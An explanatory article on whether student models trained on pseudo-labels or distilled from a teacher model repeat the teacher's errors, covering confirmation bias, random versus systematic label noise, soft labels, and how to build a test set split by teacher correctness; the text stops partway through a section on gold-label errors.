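# Does a Student Model Repeat Its Teacher's Mistakes? Testing for Inherited Errors in Self-Training

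## Teachers, students and the question of inherited errors

Developers often train one machine learning model on labels that another model wrote. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can label thousands of texts or images quickly and cheaply. Some of the model's labels are wrong, however, and the new model may learn those mistakes too. An inherited error is a mistake that the new model makes because the labelling model made it first.

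Suppose a company uses a large language model to sort 10,000 customer messages into billing questions, technical faults, cancellations and a few other classes. The language model gets 9,200 right and 800, or 8%, wrong. The company cannot tell which 800 are wrong, so it trains a small, cheap classifier on the whole set. When new messages arrive the next month, will the classifier make the same mistakes the language model would have made on them?

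The classifier might repeat the language model's errors. If the language model files every complaint about a charge after cancellation under "billing", when the company wants "cancellation", the classifier can learn that pattern. If the 800 errors are scattered slips, there is much less of a pattern to learn. Either way, the classifier will also make mistakes of its own, and a list of its wrong answers doesn't show which ones came from the labels.

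It is common to train one model on labels produced by another. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) proposes having a large language model annotate the data and training a small one on the annotations. The same model can also do both the labelling and the learning. *ABC-Align* (2026), on training language models with few human labels, describes using a language model as the source of labels, "sometimes, the training model itself".

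### Pseudo-labels, self-training and distillation

The *teacher* model supplies the labels, and the *student* model trains on them. A *gold label* is the reference answer an evaluator uses to score both models. It usually comes from a person and can itself be wrong.

A *pseudo-label* is a model's prediction that is used in training as if it were a true label. Lee (2013) defined the term in *Pseudo-Label*, which trains a neural network on labelled and unlabelled images together. Each unlabelled image is given the class to which the network assigns the highest probability, and the network recomputes these labels every time its weights are updated. Lee gave the pseudo-labels little influence at first and raised it slowly, because too much influence disturbs learning even from the labelled images. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with only 100 labelled examples, adding pseudo-labels cut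 the test error from 21.89% to 16.15%. A network with an error rate near 20% must have produced many wrong pseudo-labels, so a student can improve even when some of its training labels are wrong.

Many later methods use only the pseudo-labels in which the teacher is confident. According to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026), the dominant practice is to set a cutoff, typically a probability of 0.9 or 0.95, and treat the resulting labels as true.

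*Self-training* means training a model on pseudo-labels from itself or from an earlier version of itself. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data, and set out the classic procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the small labelled set.
2. Let it label the unlabelled examples, and keep those on which it is confident.
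3. Add these to the training set and train a new classifier on the enlarged set.
4. Repeat until no unlabelled examples remain or none passes the cutoff.

The selection in step 2 matters because, according to the survey, if the classifier labelled everything in the first round, the new classifier would perform just like the old one. The length of a round varies greatly between methods. In the classic procedure a round is a complete training run, whereas in Lee's method the labels can change with every weight update, so the teacher and student are the same network at successive points in training.

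In *distillation* the teacher is usually a separate model, often larger, and the student learns to reproduce its outputs. The student can train on the teacher's chosen class (a hard label) or on its full set of probabilities (a soft label). The company with the support messages is distilling with hard labels. A soft label for one of those messages might be 55% billing and 45% cancellation, which shows that the case was close. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, trace the idea to the 1990s, when Breiman and Shang trained a single decision tree to approximate a collection of trees. Bucila and colleagues generalized it as model compression in 2006, and Hinton and colleagues proposed matching the teacher's probabilities in 2015.

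The boundary between self-training and distillation is not sharp. Amini and colleagues also count co-training, in which two classifiers take turns labelling data for each other, as a form of self-training. For a study of inherited errors, it matters more where the wrong labels came from, and whether the student already made those errors before training on them, than what the method is called.

### "Confirmation bias" in psychology and in machine learning

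Researchers often call such errors "confirmation bias", a term borrowed from psychology. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes, usually without noticing. The best-known demonstration is Peter Wason's experiment of 1960. Wason gave 29 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule by proposing further triples, telling them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Participants who guessed something narrower, such as successive even numbers, tended to propose more triples of that kind. These also fitted the real rule, so the answer was always "yes" and could not show them that their guess was wrong. Only six participants announced the right rule at the first attempt. For each triple that fitted their current guess, these six had proposed 1.79 that contradicted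 it, compared with 0.24 among the rest.

Language models can show this bias too. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Wason's task on eleven models and found that they often proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompts that encouraged the models to consider counterexamples raised the average rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56%. The researchers then used distillation to train this habit into models. A search for "confirmation bias" and "distillation" together will therefore turn up work on how a model gathers evidence, which is a different subject from wrong labels in a training set.

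Researchers worried about wrong labels in self-training before they borrowed the term "confirmation bias" for the problem. In the December 2007 version of *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey*, Zhu wrote that a classification mistake in self-training "can reinforce itself", and mentioned algorithms that drop a pseudo-label when the model's confidence in it falls. Tarvainen and Valpola seem to have been the first to call the problem "confirmation bias", ten years later, in *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017). They used the term for the stagnation of a network that generates its own training targets. Those targets may well be incorrect, and if training gives them too much weight, the penalty for departing from them outweighs the penalty for misclassifying the labelled examples, and the network stops learning anything new.

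Their remedy was a better teacher, a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the student's weights over past training steps. On photographs of house numbers, with 250 of them labeled, the error rate was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for a network that served as its own teacher without the averaging. The lower error rate fits their diagnosis, but it doesn't show how many of the teacher's particular mistakes the student kept.

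Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, cited Tarvainen and Valpola and defined confirmation bias more narrowly, as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network makes a wrong prediction, trains on it, grows more confident in it, and becomes harder to correct. They note that other researchers call the same thing "noise accumulation".

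In this loop, the network's own answers become its training targets, and training moves its outputs closer to them. No step corresponds to Wason's participants choosing which triple to test. The closest parallel to selective evidence is the confidence cutoff, which keeps only the examples the model already labels with high confidence.

Papers from 2026 use the term in two ways. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as Arazo and colleagues do, to mean that incorrect pseudo-labels reinforce the model's existing mistakes, which then persist or accumulate during training. Yamamoto and Wainwright apply it to a student that picks up the systematic errors of a different model. One of their teachers is a set of shallow decision trees, which can only approximate a smooth curve with steps. A neural network trained to match those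 trees tends to reproduce their distortions, even though it could fit the true curve more closely.

Both uses describe a student that ends up with its teacher's errors, but this result means something different in each. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher has all the teacher's errors before training, so the open question is whether training on pseudo-labels entrenched them, left them unchanged or removed some. A separate student may not have had the errors before training. If it makes them afterwards, either it learned them from the labels or the same items are hard for both models.

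### Memorising a wrong label and repeating an error

For example, the language model might label one of the 10,000 support messages, "You charged me again after I cancelled", as "billing" when the gold label is "cancellation". If the classifier also answers "billing" for this message after training, it may have learned to treat complaints about charges as billing questions in general. It may instead have memorised the answer for this one message, as a pupil might memorise a misprint in an answer key without coming to believe anything false about arithmetic.

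A new message, such as "Why is there another payment? I closed my account in May.", can help distinguish a memorised error from a generalised one. The classifier has never seen this message, so it can't have memorised an answer. If it labels this and similar new messages "billing", it may have generalised the error. Such messages may also just be hard to classify, so a comparison with other students is necessary. Only the generalised error matters to the company, because next month's messages will all be new.

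Published measures of confirmation bias do not always make this distinction. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures it by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. This is a reasonable way to find out how many wrong labels the model is still training on, but a model could keep many wrong pseudo-labels on its training items and still do well on new ones.

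The experiments of Arazo and colleagues come closer, because they looked at both training and held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a plain pseudo-labelling method with 4,000 labelled images fitted the network's own predictions closely and reached high accuracy on the training set. Its error on held-out images was 11.40%. The researchers then added mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels, making it harder to fit any single label exactly. The held-out error fell to 7.16%. So fitting the wrong pseudo-labels went along with worse performance on unseen images. It remains unknown whether the network repeated the specific mistakes in its pseudo-labels, such as confusing cats with dogs, or whether the bad labels made it worse in general.

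A student does not necessarily learn every wrong label it trains on. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of linear regression, identifies conditions under which a student filters out some of the noise in its teacher's outputs.

A test for inherited errors therefore needs items that were not used in the student's training, with gold labels that did not come from the teacher.

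### Why overall accuracy cannot settle the matter

Comparing the student's score on such items with the teacher's does not show whether the student has inherited the teacher's errors. In an invented example, the teacher is a language model that is right on 920 of 1,000 new messages and wrong on 80. Two students trained on its labels each score 90% on those messages.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
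| Right, of the 920 messages the teacher got right | 900 | 830 |
| Right, of the 80 messages the teacher got wrong | 0 | 70 |
| Right in total | 900 | 900 |

Students A and B have the same accuracy. Student A fails on every message that the teacher got wrong and on 20 others. Student B avoids most of the teacher's mistakes but makes 90 new ones. The company should repair the labels if its student is like A, but if its student is like B, it should probably look for a better student model or more data.

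*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) puts the same point in a formula. Let *F* be the number of items on which the label was wrong and the student is right, *L* the number on which the label was right and the student is wrong, and *n* the number of all items. Then

student accuracy − label accuracy = (*F* − *L*) / *n*.

For student A this is (0 − 20)/1,000, and for student B it is (70 − 90)/1,000, so both come to minus two percentage points. Any values of *F* and *L* with the same difference give the same result, so *F* and *L* cannot be worked out from accuracy alone. A student that matches its teacher's accuracy may have copied every answer, or corrected 100 errors and lost 100 right answers.

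Distillation can make a student worse on the examples its teacher gets wrong and better on those its teacher gets right. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student did when trained without a teacher. On the background jets that the teacher correctly rejected, the student made far fewer mistakes with distillation than without it. A single accuracy figure combines these two effects and shows only the net change.

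A student's accuracy is also a poor guide to how closely it follows its teacher overall. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which high student accuracy did not guarantee high agreement with the teacher.

An evaluator can analyze real students in the same way as the table's two invented students. The evaluator runs the teacher on a test set of new items with gold labels and divides the items into those the teacher gets right (*teacher-right* items) and those it gets wrong (*teacher-wrong* items). The evaluator then scores each student separately on the two parts and, on each part, compares it with a student that trained in the same way but without this teacher's errors.

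## When a student learns an error and when it does not

Whether a student generalises a wrong label to new messages depends largely on how the teacher labelled similar ones.

### The majority-label condition

Suppose a student treats all the messages in some group alike, and all of them belong to the same true class. Let *q*ₖ be the share of these messages to which the teacher gave label *k*, out of *K* possible classes. The student outputs a single set of probabilities *s*₁, …, *s*_K for the whole group. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is then

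loss = −(*q*₁ log *s*₁ + … + *q*_K log *s*_K),

which is smallest when *s*ₖ = *q*ₖ for every class. The student therefore reproduces the teacher's label frequencies, and when it has to choose one class it chooses the most frequent label.

Now let *p* be the share of wrong labels in the group and *r* the share of the most common wrong label. The true class has the share 1 − *p*, so the student answers correctly if

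1 − *p* > *r*.

How many errors the student can tolerate depends on where they go:

- If the errors spread evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong classes, then *r* = *p*/(*K* − 1), and the true class stays on top as long as *p* < (*K* − 1)/*K*. With five classes the limit is 80%.
- If all the errors go to one rival class, then *r* = *p*, and the true class stays on top only while *p* < 1/2, however many classes there are.

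Suppose there are five classes and 70% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the true class still has 30% of the labels and each wrong class has 17.5%, so an ideal student would classify every message correctly. If the errors all fall in one wrong class, an error rate of 51% is enough to make the student misclassify the whole group.

These limits hold for very large groups. In a small group, a wrong label can be the most common by chance. If each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the wrong label is always the same one, it outnumbers the correct label in about 32% of groups of five messages, but in only about 2% of groups of 101.

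### Random and systematic errors

A *systematic error* is a mistake that the teacher makes repeatedly on items of a recognisable kind, so a student can learn it as a rule. Two teachers with the same error rate can differ greatly in how much of their error is systematic.

Imagine three teachers that each get 100 of every 1,000 support messages wrong. One makes its errors at random. Another always mislabels complaints about a charge after cancellation, which in this example are exactly a tenth of all messages, and labels everything else correctly. For the last teacher such complaints are slightly more common, 125 in 1,000, and it mislabels 80% of them. An ideal student that follows the majority label within each kind of message would do as follows on 1,000 new messages:

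| The teacher's 100 errors | Teacher's errors the student copies | Teacher's right answers the student loses | Student's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All 100 messages of one kind | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 of the 125 messages of one kind | 100 | 25 | 875 |

The labels in all three training sets are 90% correct, yet the student copies either none of the errors or all of them. In the last row it does worse than its teacher because it always makes a mistake that the teacher makes often.

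Random errors can make a less-than-ideal student less accurate without causing it to inherit its teacher's particular mistakes. For example, a student might give each new message the label of the most similar training message. If it learned from the random teacher, it would mislabel about 100 of 1,000 messages. Only about 10 of those would be messages the teacher also gets wrong, because the two models' errors are independent.

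### Which items count as similar

Nobody hands the student a list of groups. Which messages it treats alike depends on its design and on how it trains. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, worked out conditions under which a student ends up more accurate than its pseudo-labels. They call two inputs neighbours if small alterations can make them nearly coincide, as cropping might do with two photographs. Their proof needs three things:

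- *Expansion*: the neighbourhood of any small set of examples from a class is larger than the set itself, by a factor *c* greater than 1.
- *Separation*: examples from different classes are rarely neighbours.
- *Consistency*: training penalises the student for changing its answer when an input changes slightly.

Suppose the teacher labels a small set of cat photographs as dogs. Expansion implies that these photographs have correctly labelled neighbours, whose total probability is at least *c* − 1 times that of the mislabelled set. A student that answers "dog" on the mislabelled photographs must either answer "dog" on the neighbours too, contradicting their correct labels, or give neighbouring photographs different answers and incur the consistency penalty. If *c* is large enough, answering "cat" on all of these photographs gives a lower loss than either option.

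Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, developed this argument for students that are more capable than their teachers. They also relaxed the consistency requirement, so that the student only has to give most inputs the same answer as it gives most of their neighbours. Their starting point is that common models of label noise don't fit a teacher that is itself a model, because such a teacher is a fixed function of its input and its labels aren't corrupted at random. Whether the student learns the teacher's errors then depends on whether the wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

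They illustrate the student's role with a crude teacher that sorts documents by sentiment. The teacher labels documents containing "incredible" positive and those containing "horrible" negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on these two words, match every label and repeat every error. A simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, improves on the teacher's rule.

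For the support messages, paraphrases are natural neighbours. If the teacher's wrong label for "You charged me again after I cancelled" was a one-off error, it probably labelled most paraphrases correctly, and a student that gives paraphrases the same label will get the message right. If the teacher labels all such complaints "billing", the paraphrases have the same wrong label, and neither analysis guarantees that the student will correct it. An evaluator can get an idea of which case applies by having the teacher label several paraphrases of a message it got wrong.

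### Simplified models and real labellers

Students often outperform the language models that label their data. In *LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT labeled 500 texts to train a small student model on tasks such as finding the names of people and places. On a Chinese dataset, the student reached an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 74.0, compared with 70.7 for ChatGPT. With the weaker GPT-3 as teacher, the student scored 56.6 and GPT-3 scored 29.5.

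They explain this with a toy model that has two possible labels. The teacher gives the correct label with probability *p* > 0.5, which is the majority-label condition for two classes, and the student can represent any function. The student minimises its loss by assigning probability *p* to the correct label of every text, and because *p* is above one half, it always answers correctly.

The toy model assumes that the teacher is equally likely to be right on every text. But Zhang and colleagues ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, which removes randomness from its choice of words, so each text had one fixed label. They acknowledge this but reply that the predictions are still "statistically random" over the data as a whole. That wouldn't make the teacher equally likely to be right on every text. A teacher that is always wrong on one recognisable tenth of the data and right on the rest has an overall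 accuracy of 0.9, and a student that can represent any function will learn to make the same errors. A higher temperature wouldn't necessarily help, since the wrong label may still be the more likely one for those texts.

The argument predicts that any teacher that beats chance will produce a perfect student. Zhang and colleagues present it only as an intuition, and their results fall far short of that prediction. Their best method, which selected the texts the student was least confident about for labelling, gave an average F1 of 79.2 over three datasets, compared with 75.3 for the teacher. When they selected texts at random, the students also averaged 75.3.

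*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* contains a more general condition, for any number of classes. Let *R*(c, c′) be the probability that an item of class c carries the label c′ in the data on which the teacher trained. A student that trains on the teacher's two likeliest labels for each item classifies all the training data correctly if, for every class c and every wrong class c′,

*R*(c, c′) + Σ *R*(c, i) < 1,

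where the sum runs over all the wrong classes i. That sum is the total error rate *p* for class c, so the condition is 1 − *p* > *R*(c, c′), the majority-label condition once more. For a student that trains on the single likeliest label, the right-hand side is smaller than 1, so it tolerates less noise. The difference vanishes as the items of a class become identical in their features.

This theorem treats the language model as an ordinary classifier with fixed features, a simplification that the paper acknowledges. A more serious limitation for the study of inherited errors is that the theorem assumes all pairs of items within a class are equally similar and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the class. It therefore excludes the errors that a student is most likely to copy, which are those the teacher always makes on a recognisable kind of message within a class.

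The paper's experiments suggest that real language models do make such errors. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 sorted customers' questions to a bank into 77 classes and got 66% of the training questions right. If its errors had been spread evenly over the other 76 classes, an ideal student could have tolerated an error rate of almost 99%. The actual student, trained on GPT-3.5's labels, got 72.4% of the test questions right, compared with 68.9% for GPT-3.5 itself and 93.3% for the same student model trained on human labels. It thus closed only about a seventh of the gap between GPT-3.5 and a student with human labels. Ordinary noise may explain part of the shortfall, because it makes learning harder even when the majority label is right. The figures also don't show how many of GPT-3.5's particular mistakes the student repeated.

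### The Laya noise sweep

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) varied the rate and pattern of errors in a single training set. Their student, Laya, is a pretrained model with about 395 million parameters. It takes a message and a question with named options (such as which department should handle the message) and outputs a probability for each option.

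A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages, each to fit an intended answer. The same model was then given only the message and the options, and a message stayed in the set only if the model chose the intended answer. The 1,065 test messages came from the same process. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels, but not the test labels, and trained Laya on each corrupted set. In the random condition, a replaced label could become any other option with equal probability. In the confusable condition, a given label always became the same wrong option, the one to which models trained on clean labels assigned the highest probability. Khan and Misri also trained a much simpler classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short character sequences, on the same corrupted labels.

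| Replaced labels | Laya's accuracy | Change for Laya, in points | Word-frequency classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | −7.4 | 75.8% |

At the same 20% error rate, Laya lost more than twice as many points from confusable errors as from random ones. The majority-label condition is consistent with confusable errors doing more harm, but not with the size of the losses. Its limit on the rate of random errors ranges from 50% for a yes-or-no question to about 92% for a question with twelve options, and its limit for confusable errors is 50%. Every corrupted set stayed below these limits, so an ideal student would have lost nothing. Laya may have lost points partly because the groups were small. When Khan and Misri trained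 it on only half of the messages, its loss from 20% random errors rose from 3.4 to 5.6 points.

Each corrupted set had only one training run, so small differences are hard to interpret. For 10% random errors, the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so the data are compatible with either no loss or a loss of more than a point. Even two runs on clean labels that differed only in random seed disagreed on 9.5% of the test messages.

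Khan and Misri compared random errors with confusable ones but did not try sending errors to a fixed but arbitrary option, so it is unclear whether the damage came from concentrating the errors on one option or from choosing an option that resembles the right one. They also used the test messages to identify the confusable partners, which may exaggerate the harm from confusable errors.

Even the confusable errors were less systematic than those of a teacher that always fails on one kind of message. They fell on a random 20% of the messages for each option, so about 80% of any group of similar messages kept the right label. Real labellers' errors are probably somewhere between these two extremes. Answers from a language model of another family differed from the test labels on 33 multiple-choice questions. On 11 to 18 of these, the model chose the confusable partner, with the count depending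 on which messages were used to define the partners. Choosing uniformly at random among the wrong options would have given about nine.

### Prior knowledge and capacity

The word-frequency classifier was almost as accurate as Laya on clean labels, but its accuracy fell 19.5 points when 40% of the labels were randomly wrong, more than twice Laya's drop. Pretraining is a plausible reason. Laya already classified 69.4% of the test messages correctly before it trained on any of these labels, so training on wrong labels had to override some of what it had already learned. Pretraining also made it better at recognizing similar messages. But the two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

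A teacher and student can also share errors because both learned from similar web text before the teacher labelled anything. In that case, the student did not learn the errors from the teacher's labels.

A student's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can represent, can make it either more or less likely to copy an error. To copy a systematic error exactly, the student must be able to distinguish the affected items from the rest. A student that cannot distinguish complaints about a charge after cancellation from other cancellation messages will give both the same label. The error then disappears if the other messages outnumber the complaints, and otherwise spreads to the other messages. A larger student can make the distinction and so copy the error precisely. But it may also learn the task better, which would make it less likely to reproduce the wrong labels, and in some experiments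 larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors.

Too little capacity and a deficient teacher can both leave a student with poor accuracy, but they call for different remedies. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, separated them mathematically, using three small neural networks: one that defines the truth, *t*₀, a teacher *t*, and a student *s*. The true output depends on a factor that is entirely missing from the teacher. They tracked the student's average squared distance from the teacher and from the truth,

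*E*(*t*, *s*) = ½ E[(*t* − *s*)²] and *E*(*t*₀, *s*) = ½ E[(*t*₀ − *s*)²].

Hara and Hino proved that strengthening the missing factor moves the student further from the truth without changing the course of training or the student's distance from the teacher. A developer who monitors only how well the student imitates the teacher would not see this error grow. A student that lacks capacity, by contrast, fails to match the teacher. Hara and Hino also point to earlier analyses in which a student surpasses an imperfect teacher, and they attribute the difference to the kind of imperfection. Training can average out random deviations in the labels, but it cannot restore something that never appears in them.

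### Training length

*Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (Zhao, 2023) studied parsing, the task of marking the grammatical structure of a sentence. The student, a 220-million-parameter language model called T5-base, learned to match the teacher's more accurate labels faster than the less accurate ones. Partway through training, its own analysis of some training sentences was closer to the human one than the teacher's label was. Further training on such a label pushes the student towards a worse answer.

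In one of Zhao's tests, the teacher was Codex, a 175-billion-parameter model for writing code, which was given 50 human-labelled sentences to learn from. Codex had an F1 score of 74.5 on a standard collection of parsed sentences, and the student trained on its labels scored 77.2. Training only on the labels that a student had matched most closely raised the score to 78.1. When a first student relabelled the remaining sentences and a second student was trained on the combined set, the second student scored 78.6.

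Stopping training early may therefore prevent the student from copying some of the teacher's errors. Which errors it prevents depends on why the student is slow to learn them. Zhao suggests that the student first learns the patterns that occur most often. A random error fits no common pattern, so the student can only memorise it, which happens later. A systematic error that covers a tenth of the data is itself a common pattern, so if Zhao's explanation is right, the student would learn it early. Stopping early and removing labels that the student has failed to match should then both work better against random errors than against systematic ones, though Zhao did not compare the two kinds of error.

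### Hard and soft labels

With soft labels, the same loss trains the student to predict the average of the teacher's probabilities over a group. The class with the highest average probability can differ from the most common hard label.

Suppose a teacher labels 100 complaints about a charge after cancellation, for which the right label is "cancellation". On 60 of them it gives 55% to "billing" and 45% to "cancellation", and on the other 40 it gives 10% to "billing" and 90% to "cancellation". A student trained on hard labels gets 60 "billing" labels and 40 "cancellation" labels, so it learns the error. A student trained on soft labels learns the right answer, because the average soft label is 37% "billing" and 63% "cancellation". The effect reverses if the teacher is narrowly right on 60 messages, with 55% for "cancellation", and confidently wrong on 40, with 95% for "billing". Most of the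 hard labels are then "cancellation", but the average soft label is 65% "billing".

Soft labels protect against mistakes the teacher is unsure about but give more weight to its confident mistakes. Yamamoto and Wainwright note that soft labels have generally worked better in practice, although the result also depends on the direction in which the loss compares the two sets of probabilities.

Asking a language model for every plausible label is a compromise between the two. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, GPT-3.5's single label was right for 71% of the training items in a question-classification task, while its list of candidates, which averaged 1.7 labels, contained the right one for 89%. A student trained on the candidate lists got 82.5% of the test questions right, compared with 81.0% for one trained on single labels. On the banking questions, the candidate lists did slightly worse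 than single labels, at 71.4% against 72.4%. Adjusting the training targets towards the candidates the student already preferred, together with some filtering, raised accuracy to 87.8% on question classification and 76.0% on the banking questions.

### Correcting a biased teacher

More data from the same teacher averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Yamamoto and Wainwright proved a version of this for curve fitting. Their teacher fits a curve to examples with known answers, smoothing it too heavily, and then labels new inputs for the student. If the student matches the teacher's outputs, its error stays above a fixed level no matter how many examples the teacher learned from or how the student is tuned.

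Their remedy, residual-as-teacher, uses the same biased teacher for a different job:

1. Compare the student's current predictions with the known answers, and record the differences, called residuals.
2. Fit the teacher to these residuals instead of to the answers.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors on the new inputs, and adjust the student to reduce them.
4. Repeat until the student stops changing.

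Suppose a teacher halves every quantity it predicts. If the true value is 10, a student that matches the teacher learns 5. With the correction, the teacher estimates the student's remaining shortfall. A student at 5 is too low by 5, so the teacher estimates a shortfall of 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5. The next two rounds take it to 8.75 and 9.375. The teacher's bias makes each step too small, but the student keeps approaching 10 because the estimated shortfall is zero only when the student is correct. In the curve-fitting problem, the corrected student's error shrinks as the data grow, at the best rate any method could achieve.

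The correction's advantage was less consistent on real images. Yamamoto and Wainwright used photographs in ten classes and distorted the test images. They made the teachers biased by limiting their first layer to 4 or 16 units. Plain matching gave a slightly lower loss under mild distortion, but the correction gave a lower loss as the distortion increased. With one type of blur, the correction's advantage was much larger for the more limited teacher.

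The method needs examples with gold labels and a teacher that the developer can retrain in every round. The company with the support messages used a language model because it had no gold labels for its training messages, and it does not retrain that model.

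## Building the test set and dividing it by teacher correctness

To compare students on the two kinds of item, an evaluator has to establish which items the teacher gets right and which it gets wrong. The work goes in this order:

1. Set aside the test items and keep them out of every student's training data.
2. Remove any test item that is nearly the same as a training item.
3. Get gold labels from people who have not seen the teacher's answers.
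4. Run the teacher on the test items with the prompt, version and settings that produced the training labels.
5. Divide the items by whether the teacher's answer matches the gold label, and check the gold labels.
6. Fix the split before scoring any student.

### Choosing the items

The test items should come from the same source as the items the student will process once deployed. For the company with the support messages, that means a random sample of real messages.

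In self-training, step 1 applies to unlabelled items too. If a test message is in the unlabelled pool, the student trains on the teacher's pseudo-label for it, even though the training data doesn't include the gold label. The evaluator should also avoid using test items as worked examples in the teacher's prompt or to choose the training length or confidence cutoffs.

Near-duplicates can make a memorised error look like a generalised one. Suppose the training set contains "You charged me again after I cancelled" with the wrong label "billing", and the test set contains "you charged me again after i canceled!!". A student that has only memorised the training message will probably get the test message wrong in the same way. Removing exact copies would leave this test message in. Khan and Misri dropped a test message if its exact text was also in Laya's training set, but they did not search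 for near-duplicates. The same language model wrote both sets, and Khan and Misri note that its messages for a given answer resemble each other. Laya may therefore have trained on messages very close to some of its test messages.

An evaluator can look for near-duplicates by counting the short character sequences that two messages share, or by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. An overly aggressive filter would also remove messages that can reveal a generalised error, such as "Why is there another payment? I closed my account in May." Reporting the results at two thresholds would show whether the choice matters.

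### Running the teacher more than once

The teacher's answers on the test items stand in for the labels it would have given them in training, so they have to come from the same configuration as the training labels. Prompt wording can matter a lot. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, cite a swing of about five points between prompt templates on the task of choosing a word's dictionary sense in context. Their own evaluation system gives every prompt template a permanent identifier, assigns a new one after any change, and keeps the models' raw responses. The simplest precaution for a new study is to send the test items through the same labelling job as the training items and then withhold them from the students.

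In a single run, some of a language model's errors are persistent and others are due to chance. Suppose a teacher always mislabels 50 of 1,000 test messages, has a 10% chance of mislabelling each of another 300 that are borderline, and never mislabels the rest.

| Messages | Number | Expected errors in one run | Messages wrong in most of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always mislabelled | 50 | 50 | 50 |
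| Mislabelled 10% of the time | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| Never mislabelled | 650 | 0 | 0 |

One run gives 80 teacher-wrong messages, of which 50 are persistent errors and 30 are chance errors. A second run would give a largely different set of chance errors. A student that has learned the teacher's usual answer to every message repeats all 50 persistent errors but gets the other 30 messages right, so it seems to copy only 63% of the teacher's errors. Running the teacher ten times and counting a message as teacher-wrong only if most of the answers are wrong removes nearly all the chance errors. The evaluator can separately report the messages that the teacher missed only once or twice.

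Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used repeated sampling to separate these kinds of error in question answering. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature 0, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If labelling tasks behave similarly, a stronger teacher will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be the persistent kind that a student can learn.

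If the teacher labelled the training data at temperature 0, its answer at temperature 0 should decide the split, because that is the answer the student would have seen. Extra samples at a higher temperature can then show which of the questions the teacher got wrong it sometimes answers correctly.

An error can be persistent without being systematic. For example, a teacher may mislabel one oddly worded message every time but label all paraphrases of that message correctly.

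### When the teacher is unavailable or gives no answer

Companies sometimes withdraw old versions of their models before anyone thinks of testing the students. If the original pseudo-labels still exist, the evaluator can remove a random part of the labelled data from the training set, get gold labels for it, and retrain the students on the rest. The stored pseudo-labels then serve as a record of the teacher's actual answers. This method requires a new training run, and the evaluator cannot sample the teacher repeatedly.

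A newer version of the teacher is a weaker substitute. Suppose the old version mislabels 80 test messages, and the new version corrects 30 of these but makes 20 new errors. The evaluator would then count 70 messages as teacher-wrong, including 20 that the old version got right and omitting 30 that it got wrong. Before relying on a substitute, the evaluator should check how often it reproduces the stored labels, especially the wrong ones. A model from another family will probably be worse. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

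If the teacher declines to label some items, the clearest solution is to report them separately. A simple script would count them as teacher-wrong because no answer matches the gold label, but they contain no wrong answer for the student to copy, so including them would make copying look rarer than it is. Discarding them hides part of the data. The FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, warns in its statistical guidance that ignoring equivocal test results will probably bias estimates of performance. One option it suggests is to calculate the results twice, counting equivocal cases first as positive and then as negative. Items on which the teacher's confidence falls below the cutoff for selecting training labels are also best reported separately, because the student would not have trained on those labels.

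### Gold errors collect among the teacher-wrong items

When the gold label is wrong and the teacher is right, the item goes into the teacher-wrong group. Gold labels that are accurate overall can therefore be quite inaccurate in this group, which is the most important part of the test set.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 items, 3% have wrong gold labels and the teacher is truly right on 92%. We assume the two kinds of error are independent.

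- The teacher is wrong on 80 items. The gold label is right for 97% of these, which gives about 78 real mistakes.
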